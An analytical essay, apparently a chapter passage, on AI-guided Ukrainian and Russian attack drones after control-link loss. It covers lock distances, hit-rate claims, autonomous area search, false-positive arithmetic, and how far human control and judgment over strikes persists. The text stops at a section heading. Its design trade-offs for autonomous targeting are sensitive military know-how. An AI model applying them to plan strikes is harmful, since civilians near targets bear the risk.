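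A New York Times report of December 2025, partly reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a drone that lost its link after its operator had locked the target. A Ukrainian crew sent a Bumblebee, an AI-guided attack drone, against a warehouse in Borysivka that human-piloted drones had failed to hit. The Bumblebee lost its signal during the descent, continued to adjust its heading and speed, and exploded against an outside wall, as another drone's video showed. It was unclear whether it harmed any Russian soldiers. The evidence that the drone tracked its target is the newspaper's account of how it flew, since a drone could hit a stationary warehouse without tracking it.

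Evidence about moving or smaller targets comes mostly from pilots. In the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said his crew couldn't have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away without the guidance software. He said the software was trained on vehicles such as motorcycles and cars, and that if he sets a point while 2 to 3 km from a car, it adjusts to the car.

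The software can correct a pilot's rough mark when only one car is nearby, but if there are two, it may select the one he didn't mean. As long as the link holds, he can see which car it has selected and correct the choice.

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using such drones at scale and that both had turned to fibre-optic control, which was simpler and already worked. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years called it "raw". He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 m, and the drones had trouble following moving ones. In 2024, another company's chief executive had blamed weak guidance algorithms. He also said that Russian jammers along the front line, rather than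 near the targets, made it hard to stay connected after launch.

The judgment about scale is out of date. In 2024, Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance, roughly 0.5 percent of its total. Breaking Defense reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. By November 2025, according to Pavlov and Hunder, Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems and fitted some of them to thousands of drones. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that many Ukrainian drones had a target lock. No published count shows whether Ukraine reached the 2025 goal.

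Zhluktenko gave a reason for a lock that applies even without jamming. The Hornet connects to its operator through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive or sharp turn during an attack can break the link by pointing the antenna away from the satellites.

The complaints about quality are less outdated than the one about scale. Industry figures told Reuters in November 2025 that the software often still needed improvement. The officer Watling interviewed in 2025 also preferred manual control while his pilots still had video.

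### Lock distances

A lock helps only if the operator sets it before the link fails. Janes quotes Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, as saying that operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 m away, where Russian tactical jammers tend to take effect. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that a soldier whose unit tried the TFL-1 gave a shorter distance.

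| Source | Lock distance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RBC-Ukraine | 400 m, moving target | Soldier's account of a unit's trial |
| Institute for the Study of War | Under 500 m for FPV cameras | One manufacturer's tests |
| Janes | 500 to 1,000 m | Official's statement |
| Ukraine's Arms Monitor, on the TFL-1 | 500 m; 500 to 1,000 m on the maker's own drone | Maker's claim |
| CSIS, on the ZIR targeting kit | 1 km | Maker's claim |
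| CSIS, on Ukrainian systems generally | 1 km on average in combat, up to 2 km in the best conditions | Interviews |
| Pavlov and Hunder | 2 to 3 km | One pilot's account |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Recognising that a dot is a vehicle takes more pixels than following a dot that a person has already identified. Cameras and targets also differ, and a drone can follow a tank from further away than it can follow a person. Even allowing for these differences, the range of 400 m to 3 km is too wide for a single "lock distance" to describe Ukrainian drones.

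In the truck example, the link is assumed to fail at 740 m, so a lock at 400 m comes too late. Many real jammers have a shorter range. CSIS describes portable Russian sets that protect an area of 200 to 300 m around a valuable object. Against those, a lock at 400 m leaves a margin of at least 100 m, which gives the pilot about 3.6 s at the assumed speed of 28 m/s.

### Hit rates, and who measured them

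Hit rates for locked drones cluster around 80 percent, a figure that predates most of the evidence for it. In 2024, Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for defence start-ups, told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent. He predicted that drones with AI could reach around 80 percent, according to the Kyiv Post.

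The CSIS estimate of a 70 to 80 percent success rate, compared with 10 to 20 percent under manual control, came from interviews. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but CSIS ran no trial. In the same study, operators say highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. The estimated success rate would be roughly 1.4 to 2.7 times theirs, well below the three- or fourfold gain given in the study's summary.

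Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that his product had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20 to 80 percent, but called the results preliminary. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives the same claimed rate for his company's drone and says the module makes missions two to four times as successful. Both are makers' claims. In the same Kyiv Independent article, Kate Bondar of CSIS says she suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, cites the New York Times report for a hit rate of over 70 percent for attack drones supplied by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

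In the closest thing to a test by a user, all of the unit's first ten launches with the TFL-1 hit their targets, according to a Le Monde figure reported by RBC-Ukraine. With so few launches, a drone that hits 75 percent of the time would still score ten out of ten in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches. The unit's pilots may also have chosen good weather and easy targets for these first launches.

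None of these figures comes from an independent trial that compared locked and manual drones against the same targets under the same jamming. Several also leave unclear what counts as an attempt. If 60 of 100 drones get close enough to lock a target and 80 percent of those hit it, the maker can truthfully advertise an 80 percent hit rate, even though only 48 of the 100 drones launched hit their targets. That would be only slightly better than the 43 percent Jajcay's team achieved flying manually, though his count was stricter because the warhead also had to explode properly.

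A lock probably helps when the link fails during the final approach, because without one the drone would hold its heading or crash. How much it helps over a whole campaign is unknown.

### What the operator decided, and what is lost

When the operator locks onto a truck, they decide to attack that particular object based on what the picture shows at that moment. If the link then fails, the operator can no longer correct or abort the attack.

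The pilot's corrections matter even with a perfect lock. On the VGI-9, the pilot can nudge the drone with the control stick during the final approach, for instance towards the thinnest armour on a tank. Without the link, the drone should still hit the tank, but not necessarily in a place that destroys it. Azhnyuk's firm and its competitors may improve on this. Corrections made for other reasons, such as steering for the end of a truck furthest from a farmhouse, are harder to automate because the software would have to take those reasons into account.

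Losing the ability to abort has worse consequences, and good tracking can add to them by taking the drone away from the surroundings the operator looked at. A drone that holds its heading explodes roughly where it was pointed when the link failed, so the operator has at least seen the place. But a drone locked onto a truck follows it. If the truck drives off at 5 m/s, the explosion happens up to 130 m away, perhaps in a yard or beside a bus that the operator never saw.

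UNITED24 Media, citing the British military broadcaster Forces News, reports that operators lock onto people as well as vehicles. A soldier can drop his weapon and raise his hands in much less than 26 seconds, but the tracker would keep following him because he still looks like the same person. Bondar says that software trained on Ukraine's footage, which comes mostly from cheap cameras, can distinguish a tank from a human but not a soldier from a civilian.

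While the link holds, some systems let the operator cancel an attack after the lock. A reporter for WhoWhatWhy watched The Fourth Law test this near Kyiv on an old Lada. An employee called for an attempt from 200 m, the operator locked the car, and a marker on the screen turned from green to red as the drone took over and dived. Just before impact, the operator took back control so that the car could be used for the next run. At the speed assumed in the truck example, a dive from 200 m lasts about 7 s. There was no enemy jamming during the test, and the operator knew in advance that he would have to abort.

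Products differ in when the software starts to steer. On the VGI-9 and the TFL-1, it starts when the pilot locks the target, so the pilot can watch it work until the link is lost. TAF Drones, another Ukrainian maker, advertises a module whose homing "takes control when communication is lost", as quoted in the Kyiv Post. This gives the pilot full manual control for longer, but nobody can check that the software is following the right object once it starts to steer.

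## Flying to a preset point or continuing a search

If the control link fails before the operator has locked a target, the drone has no object to follow. It can still attack if the crew has stored a location to hit, or an area to search and a list of objects to look for there.

### Navigating to a place

A drone sent to a preset point flies to the stored coordinates and dives, regardless of what is there when it arrives. Cheap FPV drones without navigation sensors can't do this, but Ukraine's medium-range drones can. They strike targets about 30 to 200 km behind the front, according to *Middle-strike operations*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Axe (2026), in *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves*, reports that Ukrainian special forces expect these drones to lose contact with their operators occasionally. A backup navigation system takes over when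 weather, terrain or jamming breaks the link.

The backup can't depend on satellite navigation, which Russian jammers often block or falsify more than 50 km behind the front. It uses inertial sensors and corrects their drift by map matching with a downward-looking camera. Before launch, the crew loads satellite images with known coordinates. In flight, the software uses the inertial estimate to choose roughly which part of these images to search, then finds the place that best fits the roads, rivers and field edges in the camera picture. If the fit is good enough, the autopilot adopts that position.

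Regular matches make the next match easier by keeping the search area small. Suppose the position estimate drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown. Ten kilometres after the last match, the drone could be 200 m off in any direction, so the software has to check a square 400 m on a side. After 50 km of fog or open water, the square is 2 km on a side, 25 times as large in area, and probably contains several places that look alike. A wrong match gives the autopilot a false position, as a false satellite signal does.

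Flying low also makes matching harder. A camera with a 60-degree view covers a strip of ground about 580 m wide from 500 m up, but only 115 m from 100 m, which may be part of a single wheat field. Bronk and Watling of RUSI, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, describe an alternative for low, level flight, in which a laser measures how the height of the ground changes below the drone and software compares those changes with a stored map. Over flat steppe, there are few changes in height to compare.

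The stored images also go out of date. Snow covers field edges, and shelling changes villages and woods. Satellite images from before June 2023 show the Kakhovka reservoir in southern Ukraine as a lake more than 200 km long, but it drained when its dam broke that month.

### When the target has left

A drone that navigates perfectly can still attack the wrong thing, because the crew chose a location and what is there may change before the drone arrives. If a drone flies 150 km at 40 m/s, the flight takes just over an hour. If the crew's last picture of the target was half an hour old at launch, it is more than 90 minutes old at impact. A truck that drove off at 50 km/h just after the picture was taken could by then be 77 km away.

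Preset points therefore suit depots, bridges and command posts better than vehicles. But people move in and out of buildings too. Soldiers may have left a warehouse, and a family may have come to salvage the roof. An operator with a working video link might see the family in the last minute and abort. After link loss, the drone attacks based on information from before the link was lost. Its software can compare the building with a stored image to confirm that it is the right one, but the comparison doesn't show who is inside.

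A crew could limit the damage by storing a time after which the drone breaks off the attack. This helps if the drone is delayed, for example by a headwind, but not if the family arrives early.

In the attack on the truck, the link is assumed to fail 740 m and 26 s before impact. A drone with the right equipment could still fly to the truck's reported coordinates. If the coordinates are off by 20 m, the drone misses the 7 m truck even if the truck hasn't moved, and it may hit the farmhouse.

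### Searching an area alone

To attack moving vehicles, a crew can give the drone an area to search instead of a point. An officer of Ukraine's Azov Corps told TWZ in June 2026 that Ukrainian units divide a supply road into sections and send drones to them "in hunting mode". Intelligence officers set the priorities, such as a type of vehicle carrying a certain cargo. Software can check the vehicle type from the camera image, but not the cargo inside. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of such drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and have AI direct them onto targets as they find them.

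An operator normally watches the drone's search. If the link fails and the drone continues alone, it needs a stored rule for each decision the operator would have made.

The search area needs a boundary, and the drone must track its position to stay inside it. Suppose the area is a square 2 km on a side and the drone's position may be wrong by 300 m. To be sure of staying inside, the drone must keep 300 m from every edge, which leaves a square 1.4 km on a side, or about half the area. Without that margin, it may end up searching the next village. A specialist whom UNN interviewed in September 2026 warned that a system error during a 200 km flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

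The search also needs a time limit. At the assumed 40 m/s, a drone that sees a strip 300 m wide covers the 2 km square in under six minutes, but one pass may not be enough because vehicles drive in and out. Fuel or battery charge limits how long the drone can search, and so does enemy fire. The Azov officer said that Russia was posting people with shotguns every 50 m along critical roads. The crew's information may also be out of date before the fuel runs out. A drone sent to find an army convoy expected between six and seven would be looking at ordinary traffic if it were still searching at eight.

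The list of object types determines how much that traffic matters. Few civilian vehicles look like a mobile radar or a rocket launcher, but many look like an army truck, and some are the same model. Frontliner's *AI soldier* states that the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian surveillance drone, can distinguish 64 types of Russian military equipment.

The software scores each object, as it does when it follows a lock, but here the score measures how well the object matches a type on the list. An object that scores above a stored threshold becomes a candidate for attack. A lower threshold finds more real targets but also accepts more civilian vehicles, such as delivery vans. Camouflage can lead a crew to lower the threshold. In June 2026, Russian trucks appeared with zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls of white paint. Experts cited in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes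 through electronic warfare* believe the patterns are meant to confuse recognition software. Retraining the software on pictures of these trucks would be safer than lowering the threshold, but it takes time.

If there are several candidates, the drone can attack the first one it finds, the one with the highest score, or the type that the crew ranked highest. Attacking the first saves fuel and gives the vehicle less time to escape. If the drone looks at all of them first, it can compare them, but the best candidate may leave before the search ends. The highest score can also go to the wrong vehicle, such as a clean, well-lit civilian truck that looks more like the training pictures than a muddy army truck under a net does.

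Once the drone has chosen a target, it follows it and dives just as it would if a person had marked it. If it finds nothing before the search time runs out, it may be too far away to return. It can then land, destroy itself or fly to a preset point, though each option has problems. The worst rule would be to lower the threshold for accepting a target as the battery runs down, because the drone would then be least selective when it had failed to find a good target.

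### How many candidates are wrong

Suppose 200 vehicles are in the search area, 10 of them military, and suppose the software recognises 90 percent of the military vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of the civilian ones for military. On average, it would mark 9 military vehicles and 3.8 of the 190 civilian ones. About 30 percent of the 12.8 marked vehicles would therefore be civilian.

A maker could fairly advertise that this software recognises 90 percent of targets and correctly classifies 98 percent of civilian vehicles. But a drone that attacks at random one of the vehicles flagged as targets has a three in ten chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, because there are so many civilian vehicles that even a small error rate produces many mistakes.

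The share gets worse as military vehicles become rarer:

| Military vehicles among 200 (assumed) | Correct candidates | False candidates | Share of candidates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 3.0 | 6% |
| 10 | 9 | 3.8 | 30% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 82% |
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 100% |

If p is the military share of the traffic, r the recognition rate and f the rate of mistakes on civilian vehicles, the wrong share is

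(1 − p) f / [(1 − p) f + p r]

With these rates, half the candidates are wrong when about 2.2 percent of the vehicles are military. The same drone and software can therefore be fairly selective on a military supply road but pick mostly wrong candidates on a busy civilian road.

The last row of the table matters most for a drone that has lost its link. If every military vehicle has left and the software's errors are independent, there is a 98 percent chance that it mistakes at least one of 200 civilian vehicles for a target. The drone would therefore almost never follow its instruction for what to do when a search finds nothing.

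Changing the threshold changes both rates. Assume that a stricter setting recognises 70 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 0.5 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. With 10 military vehicles among the 200, it flags 7 of them and about one civilian vehicle, so 12 percent of the candidates are wrong. If a looser setting raises the rates to 95 and 5 percent, it flags an average of 9.5 military and 9.5 civilian vehicles, so half the candidates are wrong. For only 5 percent of candidates to be wrong while the software still recognises 90 percent of military vehicles, it could mistake only about one civilian vehicle in 400 for a military one.

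Checking each vehicle in several frames removes some errors, such as those caused by glare in a single frame, but it doesn't help when a civilian truck looks like an army truck in every frame.

Published figures rarely allow this calculation for a real system. *Smart weapons*, another page from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, states that its Avengers software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment in video that Ukrainian forces stream to a battlefield analysis system. This percentage corresponds to r. The page gives no rate for civilian vehicles mistaken for military ones, so nobody can tell how many of the detections are wrong. Because Avengers works on video sent back from the front, its results may not carry over to the smaller computer on a strike drone.

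### What Ukraine's defence ministry described in June 2026

In June 2026 the ministry explained how AI helps its medium-range drones, in a statement quoted by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. As the drone approaches a "set square" on the map, AI takes over control and a neural network starts analysing the video. If the target is an air-defence position, the software identifies the launcher or radar, puts a lock marker on it by itself and adjusts the control surfaces for the dive.

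A person chooses the square and the kind of target, and the software chooses the object. This combines a preset point with an area search. With the locks on FPV drones, the pilot marks the object instead.

The ministry also said the software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface and engine heat (Konyk, 2026, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*). The heat check needs a thermal camera and would help little in identifying a launcher parked overnight with its engine off.

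It is less clear who approves the attack. The account that Ukrinform quotes mentions no operator in the final approach. Euromaidan Press, summarising the same explanation, writes that an operator flies the drone until it reaches the target area. According to the ministry's *Middle-strike operations*, the FP-2, Hornet and Bulava can scan the ground and identify targets independently in the last kilometres. But identifying a target is not the same as attacking it, and *Smart weapons* states that a human operator makes the final decision on selection and engagement. It also says that drones can continue to a locked target after losing contact with the operator, which is consistent with this rule only if the operator approved the lock first.

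The Azov officer told TWZ that the software can recognise a target and attack it without an operator. He said his unit's policy is that the decision to attack belongs "exclusively" to the operator, although in the same answer he said a person "usually" makes it. The ministry's June description therefore probably covers what the software can do, while the policy limits how units use it.

The ministry is a first-hand source, but it was promoting a programme for which it had just allocated another 5 billion hryvnias. Its description contains no test results or error rates, and no case in which a drone chose and hit a target alone. The Azov Corps' videos show drones hitting trucks, but the footage can't show whether a person or the drone selected them. In September 2026, the radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelensky, gave a more modest assessment. According to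 Kurs' *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling*, he said that Ukraine had prototypes of drones that navigate and recognise objects by themselves but hadn't managed to mass-produce them. The ministry's count of more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use doesn't necessarily contradict him, because it includes simpler functions such as guidance to a target that a person has locked.

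### The Russian V2U

The V2U is a small Russian one-way attack drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 m. Euromaidan Press reports that it can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h. If it flies 40 km to its search area, it has at most 20 minutes left to look for a target.

The main primary source on the V2U is an analysis of its components that Ukraine's military intelligence agency published in June 2025. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency as calling the drone's key feature its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The agency's database entry, as quoted by SMG Conferences, is more cautious and lists object detection and recognition, with "automatic targeting possible". According to Interfax-Ukraine, the agency said that the drone's single GPS module "probably" meant Russia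 had given up on satellite navigation for it, and that the V2U "presumably" compared its camera picture with stored images.

The V2U carries a camera and an Nvidia computer powerful enough to run recognition software in flight. Calibre Defence notes that such a drone could detect and attack Ukrainian forces on its own if its developers had trained the software well, but adds that this assessment probably involves a lot of nuance. Finding these components in wreckage is evidence of what the drone could do, but it doesn't show how often the software was right or whether it was running during the attack.

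The early V2Us could also connect to an operator. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile carrier. An operator could have watched the video and chosen the target over that connection.

Later finds are stronger evidence. In September 2025, Beskrestnov reported at least three V2Us with no modem, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha. He concluded that the drone now had no communication channel. If he is right, nobody could have approved a target during those flights. But the drones could still have been flying to preset points, which doesn't require an operator either.

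The known attacks don't show whether the drones flew to a preset point or searched for a target. Beskrestnov said that a drone had attacked a crowd in a market, and Gwara Media (2026) cites him as saying that V2U drones attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Markets and petrol stations don't move, so stored coordinates would explain the hits as well as a search would. Gwara Media also reports that Russia began to enable AI control in the V2U in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Beskrestnov's description of a fully autonomous version the year before.

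In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone with much the same equipment as the V2U, but did not call it that. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in groups of two to six, with differently coloured wings so that they could recognise one another. They reportedly selected their targets without an operator's approval. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* combines such observations with the absence of communication parts and concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, despite civilian casualties. It relies on open sources and interviews, including some with Ukrainian soldiers. *Defining Autonomy*, which CSIS published the same year, finds only that the V2U came closest to full autonomy.

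"Likely" seems fair for the V2U as a type, but proving that a drone chose its own target in a particular strike would take more evidence. A recording from the drone's memory could show the software picking one vehicle out of several. A hit on a moving vehicle by a drone with no radio or fibre link would also be strong evidence, since nobody could have stored the vehicle's position in advance. The accounts of the market and the petrol stations rely on Beskrestnov's statements and include neither kind of evidence.

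### Searching alone but asking before the attack

A designer can also let the drone search without a link but require a person to confirm the target before it attacks. The drone then needs a connection only long enough to send a picture of the possible target and receive a yes or no from the operator. This takes far less data than live video. A 50-kilobyte picture takes 4 seconds to send over a weak link of 100 kilobits per second.

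If jamming blocks even that, the drone can leave the jammed area to send its request. From the middle of the 4 by 5 km rectangle that one Volna jammer reportedly covers, the nearest edge is 2 km away, which takes 50 s at the assumed 40 m/s. With 10 s for the exchange and another 50 s to fly back, the drone is gone for 110 s, in which time a truck moving at 15 m/s travels 1.65 km. The drone then has to find the truck again, with the same risk of confusing similar trucks as after a long gap in a lock. A second drone that keeps watching would help, provided it can identify the right truck to the first. The delay matters little if the target is a parked launcher.

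The stored rule must specify how the drone proceeds when a request for confirmation goes unanswered. If the drone is set to treat silence as a refusal, it can ask again from another place, look for a different candidate, or give up when its time runs out. If it gives up by flying to a preset point and attacking there, it still attacks without confirmation, though a person chose the place.

If the operator's silence counts as approval, the drone waits for a set time and then attacks. The operator can veto the attack only while the link works, so an enemy who jams the link removes the veto without stopping the attack. A label such as "operator confirms targets" could describe either this rule or one under which silence counts as refusal.

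The Azov officer said that the whole process could run without people "if necessary", but did not say who decides when it is necessary. A unit that sets its drones not to attack without an operator's reply will lose drones wherever jamming covers both the road and its surroundings, and those losses give it a reason to change the setting.

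## When human judgment over the strike ends

Human judgment over a strike includes at least four abilities: choosing the target, judging what harm the explosion will do to people and things nearby, choosing when to strike, and aborting. An FPV pilot with a working control link has all four until the last few seconds of the dive. Link loss can end them at different times, and some preprogrammed responses end one or two of them before takeoff.

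Judging harm differs from the other three because a pilot whose video link still works can keep judging harm after losing the ability to act on that judgment. The last human decision is therefore the last moment when someone could still choose, change or stop the attack, regardless of what they learn afterwards.

### The last human decision under each response

The table below draws on several attacks, and all the times are assumed. In the attack on the truck, the link fails 740 m and 26 s before impact. A medium-range drone loses its link 30 minutes before it reaches its target or search area, and can then search for up to 20 minutes. A long-range drone that never had a link flies 900 km at 180 km/h. The drone that requests confirmation must first leave the jammed area, as in the earlier example.

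| Stored response | Choice of object ends | Judgment of harm ends | Choice of moment ends | Abort ends | What the person then knew | Time before impact (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, return or land | Suspended until the link returns | Suspended | Suspended | Drone has already broken off | The scene at link loss | No strike |
| Self-destruct on a timer | Nobody chooses one | Launch | Launch, as a timer setting | Link loss | The planned route | Length of the timer |
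| Hold heading | Link loss | Link loss | Link loss | Link loss | Where the drone was pointing | 26 s |
| Hold course to a lock | Link loss | Link loss | Link loss | Link loss | The object and its surroundings | 26 s |
| Preset point after link loss | Launch; a place only | Link loss | Link loss | Link loss | The latest report on the place | 30 min |
| Preset point, never a link | Launch; a place only | Launch | Launch | Launch | The latest report on the place | 5 h |
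| Area search | Nobody chooses one, only a type | Link loss, for the area as a whole | Launch, as a time limit | Link loss | The traffic to expect | 30 to 50 min |
| Search, then ask; silence means no | Confirmation | Confirmation | Confirmation | Confirmation | A still picture about a minute old | At least 50 s |

With a lock, the operator has normally chosen the target and when to strike it by the time the link fails, so in practice he mostly loses the ability to abort. With an area search, he also loses the choice of vehicle, because he expected to pick one himself after the drone had found some and the link fails before he does. If the drone in the last row treated silence as approval and the link stayed jammed, the row for the area search would apply instead.

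Link loss can also remove some of the evidence for a strike. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a drone that normally identifies a target using its own software, its operator and other intelligence. If the drone loses communications, only its camera and software remain. Devitt argues that this may not be enough to justify a strike, in which case the drone may have to withdraw. This matters a great deal for a drone that is still searching, but little for one that has already locked on, since the operator finished identifying the truck before the link failed.

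### How quickly the last picture goes out of date

Suppose the last picture shows no civilians near the target, and civilians arrive at random, on average once in ten minutes. The chance that at least one arrives within t minutes is

1 − exp(−t/10)

This gives about 4 percent over the assumed 26 s and 95 percent over 30 minutes. The formula assumes that the average rate stays constant, that one arrival doesn't make another more or less likely, and that whoever arrives stays. A different rate changes the result a lot:

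| Time since the last human decision | One arrival an hour | One in ten minutes | One a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 s | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 26 s | 0.7% | 4% | 35% |
| 50 s | 1% | 8% | 57% |
| 30 min | 39% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 h | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A delay of 26 s is a small risk beside an isolated farmhouse and a large one on a busy street.

People also leave. If each visitor stays for s minutes on average and the lengths of the visits follow an exponential distribution, the chance that somebody is there at the moment of impact is

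1 − exp[−(s/10)(1 − exp(−t/s))]

If visitors stay five minutes on average, the chance that someone is present after 26 s is still about 4 percent, but after 30 minutes it is 39 percent instead of 95. Waiting longer barely changes it, because by then visitors leave about as often as they come. So even when the crew's judgment is hours old, harm isn't certain. But the picture from launch is no longer useful for judging whether the place is empty, and the crew might as well use the average for that time of day.

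In practice, people don't arrive at random. Some run away when they hear a drone, while neighbours and medics come to help after an explosion. A crew that sends a second drone to the same place should therefore expect many more people to arrive than before the first.

The formula also omits changes in the status of people who were already there. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, for example by surrendering or being wounded.

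### Is a locked drone like a fire-and-forget missile?

A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch, and the person who fired it can't recall it. Armies have used such missiles for decades, so a drone that does the same for an assumed 26 seconds at the end of its flight may not raise any new problem.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, fired where communications don't work. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomy in weapons in 2023. In his scenario, a commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target by itself, and nobody can overrule it. In his view, this involves the same accountable human decision as firing the AIM-120, an existing American air-to-air missile, and the only difference is the smarter seeker.

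People decide more about what a locked drone hits than about what Horowitz's missile hits, because the drone's operator marked one specific object. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, doesn't count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks onto a target that a person defined beforehand. Devitt compares such weapons to an arrow with stabilisers that bring it back to the archer's line. Nobody controls the arrow in flight, but it carries out what a person intended. She writes that if a child walks into the target building after the shot and is killed, people have for most of history accepted the death as terrible but not immoral, because whoever fired did their best with what they knew.

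But the drone's operator could abort after locking until the jamming cut the link, whereas the missile's firer could never abort after firing. Being able to abort may also have affected the operator's decision to lock. Suppose he sees a truck from 1 km and can't tell whether the shape beside it is a person or a fuel drum. He locks the truck anyway, since he can look again from closer and abort if he needs to. Then jamming cuts the link at 740 m (assumed), and he can no longer do either. With a missile, he might not have fired at all.

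If, as before, the operator needs 2 s to react and the drone needs 1.5 s to pull out of its dive, even a perfect link wouldn't have helped anyone who arrived in the last 3.5 s. The jamming therefore removed the operator's chance to abort for arrivals in the other 22.5 s. At an average of one arrival every ten minutes, somebody arrives in that time in about 37 of every 1,000 such attacks.

The operator wouldn't have noticed all of them. With the cheap camera assumed earlier, a person 1.7 m tall covers less than one pixel at 740 m and reaches five pixels at about 110 m, when the drone is 3.9 s from impact and it is nearly too late to abort. A car 4.5 m long reaches five pixels at about 290 m, which leaves nearly 7 s to start reacting. To see someone on foot in time, the operator would usually need the view from a second drone, which Ukrainian crews often have.

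Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, raise the same difficulty with two imaginary weapons that choose their own targets. Nobody can override Weapon A, while Weapon B's operator has a veto but very little time to use it. They say that whether a human really controls Weapon B depends on whether the operator can actually use the veto. By that standard, an abort that is available for 22.5 s but helps only if a second drone is watching gives the operator some control, though much less than 22.5 s suggests.

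*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for human control over cyber weapons. The ability to override the weapon counts for 30 percent of the score, more than any other factor, though the weights are only illustrative. A weapon gets 0 for this factor if it cannot be aborted, 0.5 if the abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if it can always be stopped. On this scale, a missile that nobody can recall would get 0 and a radio-controlled drone would get 0.5. A score of 0.5 seems too high for a drone sent against a target with a known jammer, because the channel is most likely to fail just when the operator needs it.

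The missile comparison seems right for a lock that the operator would have set even if it could not be aborted. A unit could make this its rule by telling pilots to lock only what they would fire an unrecallable missile at. The comparison fails for a provisional lock. It also does little to justify an area search, although the missile Horowitz describes does search for its target. He says that such weapons are easier to imagine where the battlefield is "cleaner", and that an autonomous tank would be a hard case because it could meet so many kinds of situations and targets. A road with farm traffic is much closer to the tank's surroundings than to the missile's.

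### Judgment exercised in advance

If nobody can judge the strike when it happens, perhaps the judgment was made earlier, by whoever chose the failsafe, the search area and the list of targets. In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when nobody can intervene in what an autonomous system does. It is modelled on the advance care directive, which patients sign to tell doctors what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Before deployment, a commander would work through many situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The directive would then record which missions and actions the commander authorises, under what conditions, and who is responsible for what.

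The planner's judgment has advantages over a pilot's in the last minute. The planner isn't tired or under fire and can ask for advice, while the pilot may have only a few seconds to decide from a noisy picture.

On Devitt's account, the planner is morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances, can act on their intentions and could have foreseen the outcome. These conditions are hard to meet for a small drone because several people share the decision. The developer who wrote the default response knows the software but doesn't know about the farmhouse. The technician who changed the setting may not know where the drone will fly. The commander knows the road and the latest intelligence, but perhaps not what the technician changed. Devitt argues that a commander who receives only part of the relevant information can't be fully responsible. It would therefore help if one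 person had to approve the response, the area and the target list together, after seeing the maker's error rates.

The person who approves the mission can foresee that buses use the road between seven and eight, that a jammer stands near the bridge, and that the software sometimes mistakes a civilian lorry for an army truck, but even they can't foresee a particular bus. They are approving a risk spread over many possible strikes. If they know that people come once every ten minutes on average, they also know that somebody will probably come within half an hour, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance.

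Devitt admits there is plenty of evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, since a patient's condition changes quickly and few people can discuss every possibility in enough depth. She answers that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions and won't revise the agreement. But that is a problem if the facts have changed. A drone that has lost its link also has nobody to interpret its instructions, as a doctor or relative at the bedside can do with a patient's directive. And the commander accepts a risk on behalf of people near the target who were never asked, whereas patients accept a risk to themselves.

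Better software could close some of the gap. Devitt suggests in an earlier paper that a projectile that could detect the child and abort by itself would be more moral. A planner could store such a rule, for instance to break off if a person comes within 20 m of the truck. With the assumed camera, however, the drone would detect a pedestrian too late for the rule to help much.

### Launching into known jamming

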